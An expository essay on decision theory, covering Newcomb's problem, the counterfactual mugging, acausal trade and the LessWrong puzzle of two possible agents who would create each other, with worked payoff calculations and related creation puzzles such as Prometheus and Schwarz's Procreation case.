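# Deals Between Possible Agents Who Would Create Each Other

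## The decision problems behind the question

A mutual creation deal is a bargain in which each of two agents creates the other, in a world that lacks the other, on condition that the other would do the same. The two never meet, and neither can make the other an offer or punish the other for backing out, so the bargain can hold only if each can work out what the other would do. Whether it makes sense to honour such a bargain is a question for decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given its beliefs and wants. Philosophers, and since 2009 contributors to the discussion site LessWrong, have approached such questions through a few thought experiments, most of which involve sums of money and a very accurate predictor.

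### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the oldest of these puzzles in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor studied the agent and put the million in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to one-box. The contents of the boxes are now fixed. The agent knows all this and also knows that the predictor is very reliable. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) put her accuracy at 99% in *Functional Decision Theory*.

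| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The two standard theories of rational choice disagree about what to do here. Both tell the agent to maximise expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results, but they disagree about which probabilities to use.

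Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probabilities. It tells the agent to choose the act that would be the best news to learn one had chosen. Someone who one-boxes will find the opaque box full 99% of the time, and someone who two-boxes will find it full 1% of the time, so the sums are:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

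A follower of EDT therefore takes one box, and with these amounts would do so whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act itself would bring about, and tells the agent to choose the act with the best expected effects. Taking one box now does nothing to fill it. Let x be the probability, whatever it may be, that the box is already full. The same x then has to appear in both lines:

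- One-boxing: x × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: x × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of x, and a follower of CDT takes both boxes. Decision theorists say that two-boxing "dominates" because it does better in each column of the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the dispute as one between efficacy (doing what produces a good result) and auspiciousness (doing what is a sign of one).

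Nobody disputes that one-boxers tend to end up richer. Causal decision theorists usually answer that the set-up rewards irrationality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they can grant that a rational person who foresaw the problem would cultivate a disposition to one-box, and still maintain that the act of one-boxing is irrational when the time comes to choose. This reply separates what sort of agent it is best to be from what it is rational to do now.

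### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Now suppose the players are exact psychological copies of each other and know it. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

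The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice replacing the prediction, as the philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979. A follower of CDT defects because she cannot affect what happens in the other room. Her copy reasons identically, so they each leave with $1,000. A follower of EDT cooperates because her cooperating is excellent evidence that her copy cooperates too.

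When two copies cooperate on these grounds, they carry out the simplest kind of acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who cannot affect or contact each other but can predict each other's choices. LessWrong's article on the subject extends the idea beyond copies. The traders need not resemble each other or want the same things, and neither needs direct evidence that the other exists, so a trader may have to estimate the probability that there is a suitable partner. Without reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement, the traders must rely on prediction to deter cheating. If one party plans to cheat at the last moment, a good enough predictor will foresee the plan and refuse to cooperate. The trade also fails if either party predicts poorly or has nothing to give that the other wants.

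Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed as a rival to both older theories, gives a different reason for the copies to cooperate. An agent who follows FDT treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other to display 7336, but their displays must agree because both depend on the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation "subjunctive dependence". It does not hold between the colours of two calculators that merely happen to be pink, since one would still be pink if the other had been green. It does hold between an agent and her copy, and between an agent and anyone who predicts her by modelling how she decides. So a follower of FDT cooperates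 with her copy and takes one box in Newcomb's problem, where she calculates the same expected payoffs as a follower of EDT, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two.

Under the theory, the agent has to reason about what would follow if a function returned a different answer from the one it does return, even though a different answer is logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that there is no satisfactory general account of how to reason this way.

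### Paying after the benefit has arrived

In the puzzles so far, the agent chooses without knowing what the other party has done. Gary Drescher devised a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent does know, because both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind *after seeing both boxes full*. The agent looks and sees that both are full.

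CDT still recommends taking both boxes, and now EDT does too. EDT recommended one-boxing before because the choice was evidence about what a hidden box contained. Here the agent can see the contents, so if the second box is full, she compares $1,001,000 for taking both with $1,000,000 for taking one. Predictors can foresee this, so followers of either theory almost always find the second box empty. A follower of FDT who sees a full box takes only that box. She reasons that the predictor consulted the same function she is now computing, and that if it had returned "take both", she would most likely be looking at an empty box. Assuming she would take both boxes if the second were empty, her expected payoff is $990,010 if the function outputs "take one" on seeing a full box and $11,000 if it outputs "take both". Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds instead that the rational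 choice is to take both.

Parfit's Hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure in a more natural setting. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the promise, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether she means it. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, followers of CDT and EDT see nothing to gain by paying. They know this about themselves in the desert, so they cannot sincerely promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there. If the driver errs equally often in both directions, an agent who would pay has an expected loss of $10,990 (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000), while one who would not has an expected loss of $990,000.

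Yudkowsky and Soares consider the two cases exactly equivalent, and find it odd that many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. In each case, an agent has already received a benefit worth $1,000,000 and must decide whether to give up $1,000. She probably would not have received the benefit if the other party had expected her to refuse.

### The counterfactual mugging

The hitchhiker who pays has had her life saved. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which the person who pays gets nothing in return. A perfect and entirely honest predictor called Omega tells a person that it has just tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and that it had decided to ask for $100 in that case. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given the person $10,000, but only if it predicted that they would pay the $100 on tails. Omega will never make another such deal with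 them. Should the person pay?

From where the person stands, paying means being $100 poorer and refusing means no change. Before the toss the same choice looked quite different:

- Being someone who pays: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
- Being someone who refuses: $0

The two calculations disagree because of updating, which means revising one's probabilities in light of what one has learned. Once the person has seen tails, the probability of heads drops to zero, so the $10,000 drops out of the sum. CDT and EDT both work this way. They select the best act available now given the agent's current beliefs, so both recommend refusing.

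The alternative is to evaluate a whole policy, meaning a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it might face. Here the relevant policies are "pay if asked" and "refuse if asked". We evaluate them from the prior standpoint, using the probabilities the agent held before learning which world is actual. Heads then still has a probability of one half, and "pay if asked" is worth $4,950. An agent who follows updateless decision theory (UDT) finds the policy that is best from the prior standpoint and does whatever it prescribes, so she pays. She accepts that the coin fell tails, but she uses that fact only to determine which part of the policy applies, not to reconsider the policy.

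The idea goes back to *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009). In Dai's procedure, an agent looks for every place where its own decision procedure is run or predicted, and chooses the output that does best across all of them. The procedure never gives the other branches zero weight. Dai's first version still picked the best response to each observation separately, and LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example of how this can go wrong. An agent sees the result of a coin toss and asks for either $10 or $20. It gets nothing if it would have asked for a different amount had the coin landed the other way. An agent that optimises each answer separately may ask for $10 because it expects its counterpart to do so. An agent that compares whole policies always asks for $20. Dai's revised version therefore chooses among complete mappings from inputs to outputs. *Wei Dai's Updateless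 Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) sets out the steps. Before receiving any input, the agent computes the expected utility of every mapping and keeps the one with the highest. When it receives an input, it returns the output which that mapping assigns.

FDT and UDT are closely related, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention that they would also prefer their agent to choose policies rather than single acts. The main difference is technical. FDT works out consequences by altering one node in a map of what depends on what, much as CDT does, whereas UDT conditions on the choice, as EDT does.

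Whether a follower of CDT or EDT could get the $4,950 by committing in advance depends on when she gets the chance. A follower of EDT would agree to pay at any time before learning how the coin fell. A follower of CDT would agree only before Omega had examined her, since after that her commitment can no longer influence the prediction. In Nesov's story there is no chance to commit early, because the person first hears of the game after the coin has landed. According to LessWrong, CDT and EDT can also favour paying if Omega predicts by running a detailed simulation, because the person being asked for $100 might suspect that she is the simulation.

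### Two meanings of "possible world"

The phrase "agents in other possible worlds" is ambiguous in a way that matters for trading with them. A possible world can be a real place that is out of reach. One example is a region so distant that no signal from it will ever reach us. Another is a different branch of the universe under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the different outcomes of a quantum event all occur. People in such places exist as fully as we do.

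In its more usual philosophical sense, a possible world is a complete way things could have gone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* gives the example of children who were never conceived but might have been born. If only the actual world exists, such a child is a merely possible agent, someone who could have existed but does not.

Nesov saw that the first meaning makes his puzzle easy to resolve. If the coin fell heads in a real parallel branch, the $100 helps to secure $10,000 for somebody, and a person who cares about her counterparts could pay for that reason alone. He therefore added a postscript in which the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of branches, so that practically nobody ever receives the $10,000. Dai, by contrast, suggested that a general decision theory should allow by default for the physicist Max Tegmark's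 hypothesis that every mathematical structure physically exists, since we cannot rule it out. Under that hypothesis, a great many apparently unrealised possibilities are real.

A toy case from LessWrong's article on acausal trade can be read in two ways. One agent values time above all and another values space. Each has some chance of landing in surroundings rich in what the other wants but poor in what it wants itself. An agent that lands there can do little for its own goal but a lot for the other's, so it may do best by running the other agent, provided the other would return the favour. The probabilities might measure how many real environments of each kind there are, or uncertainty about the only environment that exists. The expected values are the same on both readings, but if only one environment exists, only one of the two favours is ever done.

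## The deal stated exactly

The agents who value time and space each want the other's help with a goal, but a mutual creation deal doesn't require this. Two people who dislike each other and have no common project can still offer each other existence. *The Creating Bob the Jerk problem*, posted on LessWrong in June 2012, is about such a deal. It links to *You're in Newcomb's Box*, an earlier puzzle in which a creator makes only the people he predicts will choose a certain way.

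Ann lives in a world where Bob has never existed. Omega, the predictor from the counterfactual mugging, has left her a machine that could create him. Bob would be a disagreeable man, and Ann's life would go somewhat worse with him around. But if Bob had existed instead of Ann, he would have had such a machine too, and he would have created her if and only if he predicted that she would create him. Ann knows all this and must decide whether to switch the machine on.

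### What the deal requires

Ann and Bob each need a home world, a possible world in which they come to exist without the other's help. The deal therefore makes sense only if Bob might have come to exist without Ann, say by having parents. If "Bob" just means "the man Ann would make with the machine", then no world contains Bob without Ann, so he could never have been in a position to create her and has nothing to offer. The machine must also be able to reproduce Bob from a description, and the result must count as Bob by his own standards, or he gains nothing when Ann keeps her side.

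In the simplest version, exactly one of the two home worlds is actual. Let p be the prior probability that it is Ann's, and 1 − p the prior probability that it is Bob's. For example, suppose a coin toss decided who would be born, Ann on heads and Bob on tails, and the coin came up heads. Then p is the prior probability of heads. Other possible worlds may contain both of them from the start, or neither. Nobody in those worlds has to decide whether to create the other, so Ann's policy makes no difference there and we can leave those worlds out of the sum.

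Both parties need the power to create each other. Ann's machine only lets her create Bob. To get anything in return, she needs Bob to have had a machine in his home world.

Ann and Bob cannot sign a contract, so they have to rely on predicting each other's choices. LessWrong's article *acausal trade* considers cases where a trader either learns from outside that her partner exists or has to estimate how likely that is. Ann's position is odder because she knows that Bob does not exist. She has to estimate how likely his home world was before the coin landed, and what he would have done there. Bob would have had to predict Ann's choice without being able to observe her, presumably by working through a detailed description of her.

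Ann must also prefer existing to never having existed. *You're in Newcomb's Box* distinguishes this from wanting not to stop existing. A person could want only the latter, but that would give her no reason to want Bob to create her. The post expresses the preference Ann needs, and suggests that most people probably also "score the universe higher" for having them in it. Let v be the value to Ann of existing, on a scale where never existing scores 0.

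The last condition is that Bob's existence makes Ann worse off by some amount c, which is more than zero. If she would enjoy his company, she could create him for that reason and would need no deal. c must also be less than v, because if sharing a world with Bob were worse for Ann than never existing, she would not want him to create her.

### One act of creation in each world

Ann creates Bob and Bob creates Ann. Put like that, the arrangement sounds like a time-travel story in which two people are each other's parents. But if both keep the deal, this is all that happens in each world:

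| | Ann's home world | Bob's home world |
|---|---|---|
| Who exists without the other's help | Ann | Bob |
| Who creates whom | Ann creates Bob | Bob creates Ann |
| Who gains from the creation | Bob | Ann |
| Who bears the cost | Ann | Bob |

Causes run in one direction in each column, from an ordinary birth to a creator and then to the person created, so nobody is among the causes of their own existence. The terms of the bargain are circular, however, because Bob's choice depends on what Ann would do, and hers may depend on what he would do. Whether two such conditional policies have a definite outcome is a separate question from whether anything causes itself.

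The table also shows that Ann has to create Bob only in her home world, where she exists because of her parents and has received nothing from him. In the other world she owes him her existence, but he already exists, so she has nothing to do in return. The same is true of Bob with the roles reversed. Neither ever finds out whether the other would have kept the bargain, because each predicts a choice that the other would make only in a different world.

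This affects which of the earlier arguments Ann can use. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an online explanatory article, gives two reasons for leaving the visible $1,000 behind. One is essentially FDT's argument that a different decision would have meant an empty box. The other is the updateless argument that taking one box is the best policy from the prior standpoint.

Only the second of these reasons is open to Ann. Had she been the sort of person who refuses, she would have existed in her home world just the same, without Bob, because his prediction had no influence on whether she was born there. So if she updates on being in her home world, she can find nothing that she would have lost by refusing, even if she reasons about her decision procedure as FDT does. To find a loss, she has to give weight to a world that she knows is not actual.

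The counterfactual mugging has the same structure, so we could remove Bob from the story. Suppose a creator tosses a coin. On heads he creates Ann and later asks her for a sacrifice worth c. On tails he creates her, with a life worth v − c, only if he predicted that she would have made the sacrifice on heads. Ann's calculation is the same as before. Including Bob adds a second person who has to make the same choice with the roles reversed.

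*Counterfactual Mugging* points out that if Nesov's person had known about Omega's game earlier, she could have signed a contract under which she would lose $1,000 if she refused to pay. Ann's case is harder because the toss decided whether she would be born, so she could not have signed such a contract beforehand, even in principle.

### The value of each policy before the toss

Take v = 100, c = 30 and p = 0.5, and suppose for now that Bob predicts perfectly. If Ann's policy is to create him, she and Bob exist together in both worlds. If her policy is to refuse, she exists alone in her home world and does not exist in his.

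- Creating: 0.5 × (100 − 30) + 0.5 × (100 − 30) = 70
- Refusing: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

In general, creating is worth v − c and refusing is worth pv, so creating is better whenever (1 − p)v > c. With a fair coin, Ann should create Bob if his presence would take away less than half the value of her existence.

The difference of 20 is Ann's expected gain minus her expected loss. By creating Bob, she loses 30 in her home world and gains 70 in his. Each world has a probability of one half, so her expected loss is 15 and her expected gain is 35. The possible gain is only 2.3 times the possible loss, compared with a hundred times in Nesov's case, so fairly small changes to the numbers can reverse the verdict.

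The prior standpoint would not be enough to recommend creating if Bob's choice had no connection with Ann's. Suppose that he has simply made up his mind, one way or the other, without predicting her. Ann's expected payoffs, still calculated before the toss, are then:

| | Bob would create Ann | Bob would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Ann would create Bob | 70 | 35 |
| Ann would refuse | 85 | 50 |

Refusing is 15 better for Ann in each column. If Bob has the same values as Ann, his payoffs mirror hers, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. An agent who calculated from the prior standpoint but treated Bob's choice as fixed, as CDT does, would still refuse. To get from 50 to 70, Ann has to compare the two cases in which their choices match, and good prediction justifies this comparison.

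In the simplest model in *Acausal trade*, the opening post of a LessWrong series, agents are in separate rooms. Each exists with some probability, acts only in its own room and may accept a loss to benefit the others. The agents take their chances of existing as given and trade in whatever else they value. Ann and Bob, by contrast, trade the chance of existing itself. Their deal raises each one's prior probability of existing from one half to one, but each must accept the other's company. *Acausal trade* lists trade before existence among the complications it leaves aside.

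### The value of each choice once Ann exists

Ann decides after the coin has landed. She exists and Bob does not, so she knows that she is in her home world. Her life will be worth 70 if she creates him and 100 if she does not. The difference is c, which does not depend on v, p or the accuracy of Bob's prediction. Followers of CDT and EDT will therefore refuse to create him. A follower of UDT will create him, because before the toss the policy of creating was worth 70 and the policy of refusing was worth 50.

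The reversal does not depend on exactly what Ann updates on. Suppose she updates only on the fact that she exists, and not on which world she is in. If prediction is perfect, a policy of creating gives her a life worth 70 in either world, while a policy of refusing gives her a life worth 100 in her home world and no life in the other. If we average over the worlds in which she exists, creating is again worth 70 and refusing 100. Creating Bob comes out ahead, by 70 to 50, only if we average over both worlds and count her absence from one as 0.

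### How good the predictions have to be

Now suppose that Bob predicts Ann correctly with probability r and is equally likely to err in either direction. He might fail to create her even though she would have created him, or create her even though she would have refused. The values of the two policies become:

- Creating: p(v − c) + (1 − p) × r × (v − c)
- Refusing: pv + (1 − p) × (1 − r) × (v − c)

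Subtracting the second line from the first shows that creating is better when (1 − p)(2r − 1)(v − c) > pc. With the same numbers as before:

| Accuracy of prediction (r) | Creating | Refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 50 |
| 90% | 66.5 | 53.5 |
| 80% | 63 | 57 |
| 71.4% (5/7) | 60 | 60 |
| 60% | 56 | 64 |
| 50% | 52.5 | 67.5 |

Creating is the better choice only if r exceeds about 0.71. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of EDT should take one box if the predictor's accuracy is just over 50.05%, because the million is a thousand times the sum at risk. Ann has less to gain relative to what she gives up, so she needs a better predictor. Bob would also have to reach this accuracy when predicting a one-time choice by a woman he has never met.

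The errors need not be symmetrical. Suppose that Bob would create Ann with probability a if her policy were to create him, and with probability b if her policy were to refuse. In the example, creating Bob is better for Ann only if a − b is more than 3/7, or about 0.43. If Bob creates 95% of those who would create him and 60% of those who would not, the difference is only 0.35, which gives Ann too little reason to create him. Her decision turns on how much his choice depends on hers, so she has too little reason to create a Bob who would create almost anybody or almost nobody.

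### Whether both parties would accept

Bob's home world has a prior probability of 1 − p, so if he has the same values as Ann and predictions are perfect, he compares 70 for creating with 100(1 − p) for refusing. He gains from the deal only if p is above 0.3, and Ann gains only if p is below 0.7, so outside that range one of them does better by refusing.

Suppose that p is 0.2. The deal would raise Ann's expected payoff from 20 to 70. But Bob's home world was very likely to come about anyway, and refusing is worth 80 to him. Ann can predict that he would refuse, so she has no reason to create him either. The range of p that works for both of them shrinks as prediction gets worse. With an accuracy of 90%, p has to lie between about 0.35 and 0.65, and at an accuracy of 5/7 the range shrinks to nothing. Even with perfect prediction, no value of p works if each would take away more than half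 of the value of the other's existence. With c = 60, for example, Ann needs p to be below 0.4 and Bob needs it to be above 0.6.

The two home worlds therefore have to be roughly equally likely. A fair coin would guarantee this, but there is usually no coin, and it is hard to say how likely it was that some hypothetical person would exist instead of oneself. One proposal gives simpler worlds more weight by halving a world's prior probability for each extra bit (binary digit) in its shortest complete description. This appears to make Bob's world less likely. By definition, he would create Ann in particular, so a description of him seemingly has to include a description of her as well as everything else about him.

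If so, a small difference in the length of the two home worlds' descriptions would ruin the deal. If Bob's home world takes one more bit to describe than Ann's, p is 2/3, and creating is still better than refusing, at 70 to 67. With two extra bits, p is 0.8, and refusing is better, at 80 to 70. With ten extra bits, Ann's home world is about a thousand times as likely as Bob's, and she should not give up more than about 0.1 to create him.

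The argument is weaker than it looks, though, because it applies equally to Ann. If she keeps the deal, she is a woman who would create Bob in particular, so a full description of her would have to include him. In any case, neither description has to contain the other person's blueprint. "Create anyone who would do the same for you" is a short rule, and Bob could arrive at the idea of Ann by reasoning, just as she arrived at the idea of him. Ann could also make her partner more probable by describing him more loosely, as any of the many possible people who resemble Bob. But the more loosely she describes him, the less she can say about whether he would have created her, which may offset the gain in probability. The set-up alone does not show that Bob is negligibly improbable or that p is anywhere near one half.

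### What the calculation takes for granted

The conclusion that Ann should create Bob also relies on several assumptions that the arithmetic cannot check:

- Bob's response to Ann has a definite answer, even though his policy refers to hers and hers may refer to his.
- The prior probabilities mean something although only one of the two worlds is real, and Ann and Bob agree on what they are.
- Bob is the only possible partner whom Ann needs to consider. A rival who would create her only if she did *not* create Bob would give her a reason to refuse.
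- The prior standpoint has authority over Ann, who never occupied it and who knows how the coin fell.
- Never existing can have a score at all, and it makes sense to put that score on the same scale as the value of a life.
- Ann loses nothing worse than her existence in Bob's home world if she would refuse. If Bob would instead create people who refuse and then make them miserable, the same kind of sum would favour giving in to him.

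## Choices on which one's own existence seems to depend

Ann exists in her home world whether or not she would create Bob. In several related puzzles, the chooser's own existence seems to depend on her choice, because her creator would probably not have made anyone who chooses differently. The chooser in these puzzles never creates her creator in return. They look like simpler versions of Ann's problem, and both people who accept the deal and people who reject it often reason from them.

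### Prometheus and the blueprints

*You're in Newcomb's Box*, a 2011 LessWrong post by HonoreDB, describes a person whom Omega offers two boxes, A and B, containing $100 each. She may take both or only Box B, and her choice has no other consequences. Before she chooses, Omega tells her that a god called Prometheus made her. Prometheus looked through many blueprints for human embryos and guessed how each would grow up to choose in this situation. He created those he expected to take only Box B and filed the rest away. His guesses were very good but not perfect.

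Taking both boxes gets her an extra $100. HonoreDB suggests that she should think of herself as being in Box B along with the money, so that by taking both boxes she makes it likely that she never existed at all. Suppose that existing is worth $1,000,000 to her and that Prometheus guesses correctly 99% of the time. From the prior standpoint, the two policies are worth:

- Taking only Box B: 0.99 × $1,000,100 = $990,099
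- Taking both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,200 = $10,002

With these amounts, taking one box is the better policy as long as Prometheus guesses very slightly better than chance. But once she exists, the figures are $1,000,100 for one box and $1,000,200 for both, so CDT and EDT recommend taking both. FDT recommends taking only Box B if Prometheus guessed by working out how she would decide. If her decision procedure had returned "take both", he would probably have left her blueprint in the file.

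The reasoning is the same as in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, but her own existence replaces the visible million. This change undermines a popular argument for one-boxing, that one-boxers are the ones who end up rich. Here, as a commenter on the post observed, everyone who takes both boxes leaves with $200 and everyone who takes one leaves with $100. If Prometheus looked at 10,000 blueprints of each kind, he would make about 9,900 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers, and every two-boxer would be better off than any one-boxer. Two-boxers do worse only if we count the 9,900 unused two-boxer blueprints as people who did badly.

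Other commenters wondered how Prometheus makes his guesses. If he runs a simulation detailed enough to have experiences, the person facing the boxes might be the simulation. Even CDT can then recommend taking only Box B, just as it can recommend paying in the counterfactual mugging, but only if she cares about being made again outside the simulation. One commenter did not care about that at all. If Prometheus can guess without creating a mind, this reason for taking only Box B no longer applies.

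### Evolution in the role of Prometheus

HonoreDB meant the story to lead one-boxers to a conclusion they wouldn't want to accept. Anyone who takes one box for the sake of having existed seems also to owe something to natural selection, which the post calls Azathoth, after the mindless god in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. A knife has a handle because somebody will want to hold it, and in Newcomb's problem the box is full because the agent will leave the other one behind. By the same logic, HonoreDB argues, a person exists because she will have many children. If so, a one-boxer who values having existed should make sacrifices to have more descendants, even where that means cheating or worse. HonoreDB didn't believe this conclusion and asked readers to refute it.

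In reply to the objection that nobody can bargain with a mindless process, HonoreDB argued that a physical law could fill the boxes just as Omega does, and a one-boxer would still want the million. That seems right, but it shows only that a mindless process *could* stand in the right relation to our choices. Natural selection doesn't appear to, because whether we would go on to have children played no part in our ancestors having them.

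HonoreDB tried to repair the argument with a predictor that doesn't model anyone. Suppose Omega finds the past player who most resembles you, and fills the box if that player took one box. If there is a 95% chance that you will choose as that player did, Omega in effect predicts your choice with 95% accuracy. A commenter replied that the cases still differ, because your parents play the part of the similar player and you know from your own existence that they had children. The million is therefore certain to be in the box, and you can take the extra $1,000 as well.

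This reply also implies that one should take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent can see the million. Someone who would leave the $1,000 behind there needs a different reason for ignoring evolution. Another commenter argued that our ancestors had never heard of bargaining with natural selection, so they can't have decided to have children because of it, and our decision about whether to accept the argument tells us almost nothing about theirs. The commenter imagined a planet where conditions had stayed the same for a vast number of generations and no message could pass from one to the next. People there might reasonably suppose that their ancestors had all thought about the matter in the same way, and HonoreDB's argument might then have some force.

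Ann's decision depended on how strongly Bob's choice depended on hers. Our ancestors' choices hardly depend on ours at all, so a one-boxer has no reason to do what evolution favors in return for existing, however highly she values her existence.

### The smoking lesion

Some readers thought HonoreDB had picked the wrong comparison, and that the evolutionary case resembles a puzzle called the smoking lesion. Suppose a lesion causes cancer and also tends to make people smoke, but smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. A woman who would enjoy smoking doesn't know whether she has the lesion. Should she smoke?

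CDT recommends that she smoke, because abstaining would not remove the lesion. FDT agrees, because the lesion wasn't caused by anyone predicting her decision. EDT appears to recommend abstaining, because learning that she smokes would be bad news about her health. Defenders of EDT often answer with the tickle defence, which *Did EDT get it right all along?* traces to Ellery Eells's 1982 work. If the lesion works by giving people a desire to smoke, a woman who notices the desire already has the bad news, and smoking gives her no more.

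In the evolutionary case, genes that dispose people to act well at the expense of having children correspond to the lesion, and acting well corresponds to smoking. Carriers of these genes are less likely to have been born, just as people with the lesion are less likely to be healthy. A person who takes one box in Newcomb's problem but smokes in the smoking lesion problem can therefore do what she thinks is right without worrying that she is making her own existence less likely.

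One reader of *You’re in Newcomb’s Box* disputed the comparison. The lesion produces an urge, and the woman can still decide whether to act on it, whereas the contents of Newcomb's box depend on the final decision. If a gene governed people's final decisions about having children, then ancestors who carried it would have decided as you do, and deciding to stay childless would imply that you were never born. But no gene controls decisions that completely. Another reader answered that your ancestors had children whatever genes they carried. A gene that makes childlessness somewhat more common is much closer to the lesion than to a predictor.

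*Did EDT get it right all along?* describes the Coin Flip Creation problem, in which a coin toss fixes your final decision without predicting it. On the day Omega creates you, it tosses a coin. On heads, it makes you someone who will take one box in this problem and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box. On tails, it makes you someone who will take both boxes and leaves the opaque box empty. EDT recommends taking one box, because that would show that the coin had come up heads, and the post argues that EDT is right. CDT recommends taking both, as does timeless decision theory, an earlier relative of FDT, because the coin settled both the choice and the contents independently of anyone's reasoning.

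In the post's next version, Omega still tosses the coin and makes the person accordingly, but simulates her choice before filling the box. The post describes it as puzzling that UDT would probably switch from two boxes to one even though the odds are the same. A commenter objected that the people Omega makes don't really choose, since someone made on tails might become convinced that one box is best and then find herself taking both anyway.

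The same question arises about Prometheus, because HonoreDB never says what he looks for in a blueprint. He might imagine the adult's train of thought, or he might have noticed that embryos with a certain gene tend to take one box. FDT recommends taking one box if he follows the adult's reasoning but both if he only checks for the gene, even if his guesses are equally good either way. The philosopher William MacAskill has objected to this kind of sensitivity. He imagines a physical process that merely correlates with people's choices and is changed in small steps to be more like a predictor. At some point FDT would have to change its recommendation abruptly, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical difference could matter so much.

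Heighn, another LessWrong contributor, defends the theory in *Defending Functional Decision Theory*. Heighn argues that a process that only looks at a gene doesn't compute the chooser's function, so the subjunctive dependence that FDT relies on is missing. Heighn adds that abrupt changes in which choice is better are common anyway, since a very small drop in the predictor's accuracy can make two-boxing the better choice in Newcomb's problem. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid replies that a creator who looks at somebody's brain to see what it will output is predicting her, whether or not he runs the same computation, and that the payoffs and odds are the same either way.

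Heighn's point about accuracy explains how a small change can alter a close decision, but not why the right choice should differ between two equally accurate creators. To explain that, FDT needs a criterion for when a rough guess about someone counts as computing her function. Its defenders have not yet given one that would settle the case of a god looking through embryos.

### When the creator asks for more than $100

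Losing $100 matters little compared with existing, so it is easy to go along with Prometheus. ArisKatsaris, an early commenter on the post, proposed a harsher version. In it, everyone Prometheus makes can choose between horribly mutilating themselves and receiving a million dollars, and he creates only people he expects to choose mutilation. ArisKatsaris would take the money. If Prometheus is right 99.99% of the time, there may be ten thousand self-mutilators for every person like ArisKatsaris, but he knows which kind he is and sees no reason to do what most of the others do.

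Suppose existing is worth 100, the money adds 10, and Prometheus's accuracy is 99.99%. From the prior standpoint, taking the money is then worth 0.0001 × 110 = 0.011. Mutilation is the better policy if life afterwards is worth even slightly more than that, so a nearly perfect Prometheus could demand almost everything that makes a life worth having. He could not demand so much that the person would rather never have existed, because then none of the theories would give the person a reason to comply.

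HonoreDB liked the example and thought it had counterparts in ordinary life. Some parents are justifiably confident about how a child will turn out and would not have had the child otherwise. A grown child who takes one box for Prometheus seems to have the same kind of reason to live up to their expectations, even if those expectations are repugnant. The strength of that reason depends on how the parents formed their expectations. Parents who go by family resemblance are more like the gene-checking god than like one who follows the child's reasoning.

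omnizoid and Heighn argued over a very similar case, in which a predictor creates only people who will cut off their own legs. Everyone in the case prefers existing with legs to existing without them, and prefers either to not existing. Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, accepts that such people should cut off their legs. A person's decision procedure doesn't operate only when she picks up the saw, Heighn says. It also operates in the predictor's head, before she exists, and if it says no there, the predictor will not make her. omnizoid answers that people make decisions only once they exist, and that from then on nothing they do can bring it about that they don't.

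Neither of these claims refutes the other. omnizoid grants that it may be worth *being* the sort of person who would cut off her legs, but denies that this makes cutting them off rational. Heighn thinks that if it is best to be someone who does a thing, then it is best to do it. The case has the same structure as the $100 case, but it makes the disagreement vivid because the loss is so great and the reward arrived so long ago.

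### A father who faced the same choice

Unlike the Prometheus case, in which Prometheus examines the people he makes, Schwarz's Procreation case in *On Functional Decision Theory* has no predictor. A man is wondering whether to have a child. He is sure that it would make his life miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, his father would quite likely have had none. So under FDT, he should have a child, which Schwarz considers a serious objection to the theory.

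Let a childless life be worth 100 to the son, a life with a child 30, and never existing 0. Suppose that his father's choice matches his own with probability 0.9. From the prior standpoint, his options are worth:

- Having a child: 0.9 × 30 = 27
- Not having one: 0.1 × 100 = 10

Given that he exists, though, he gets 30 if he has a child and 100 if he doesn't. The recommendation to have a child depends on a fairly strong link between the generations, which with these values means a chance of a match above about 77%.

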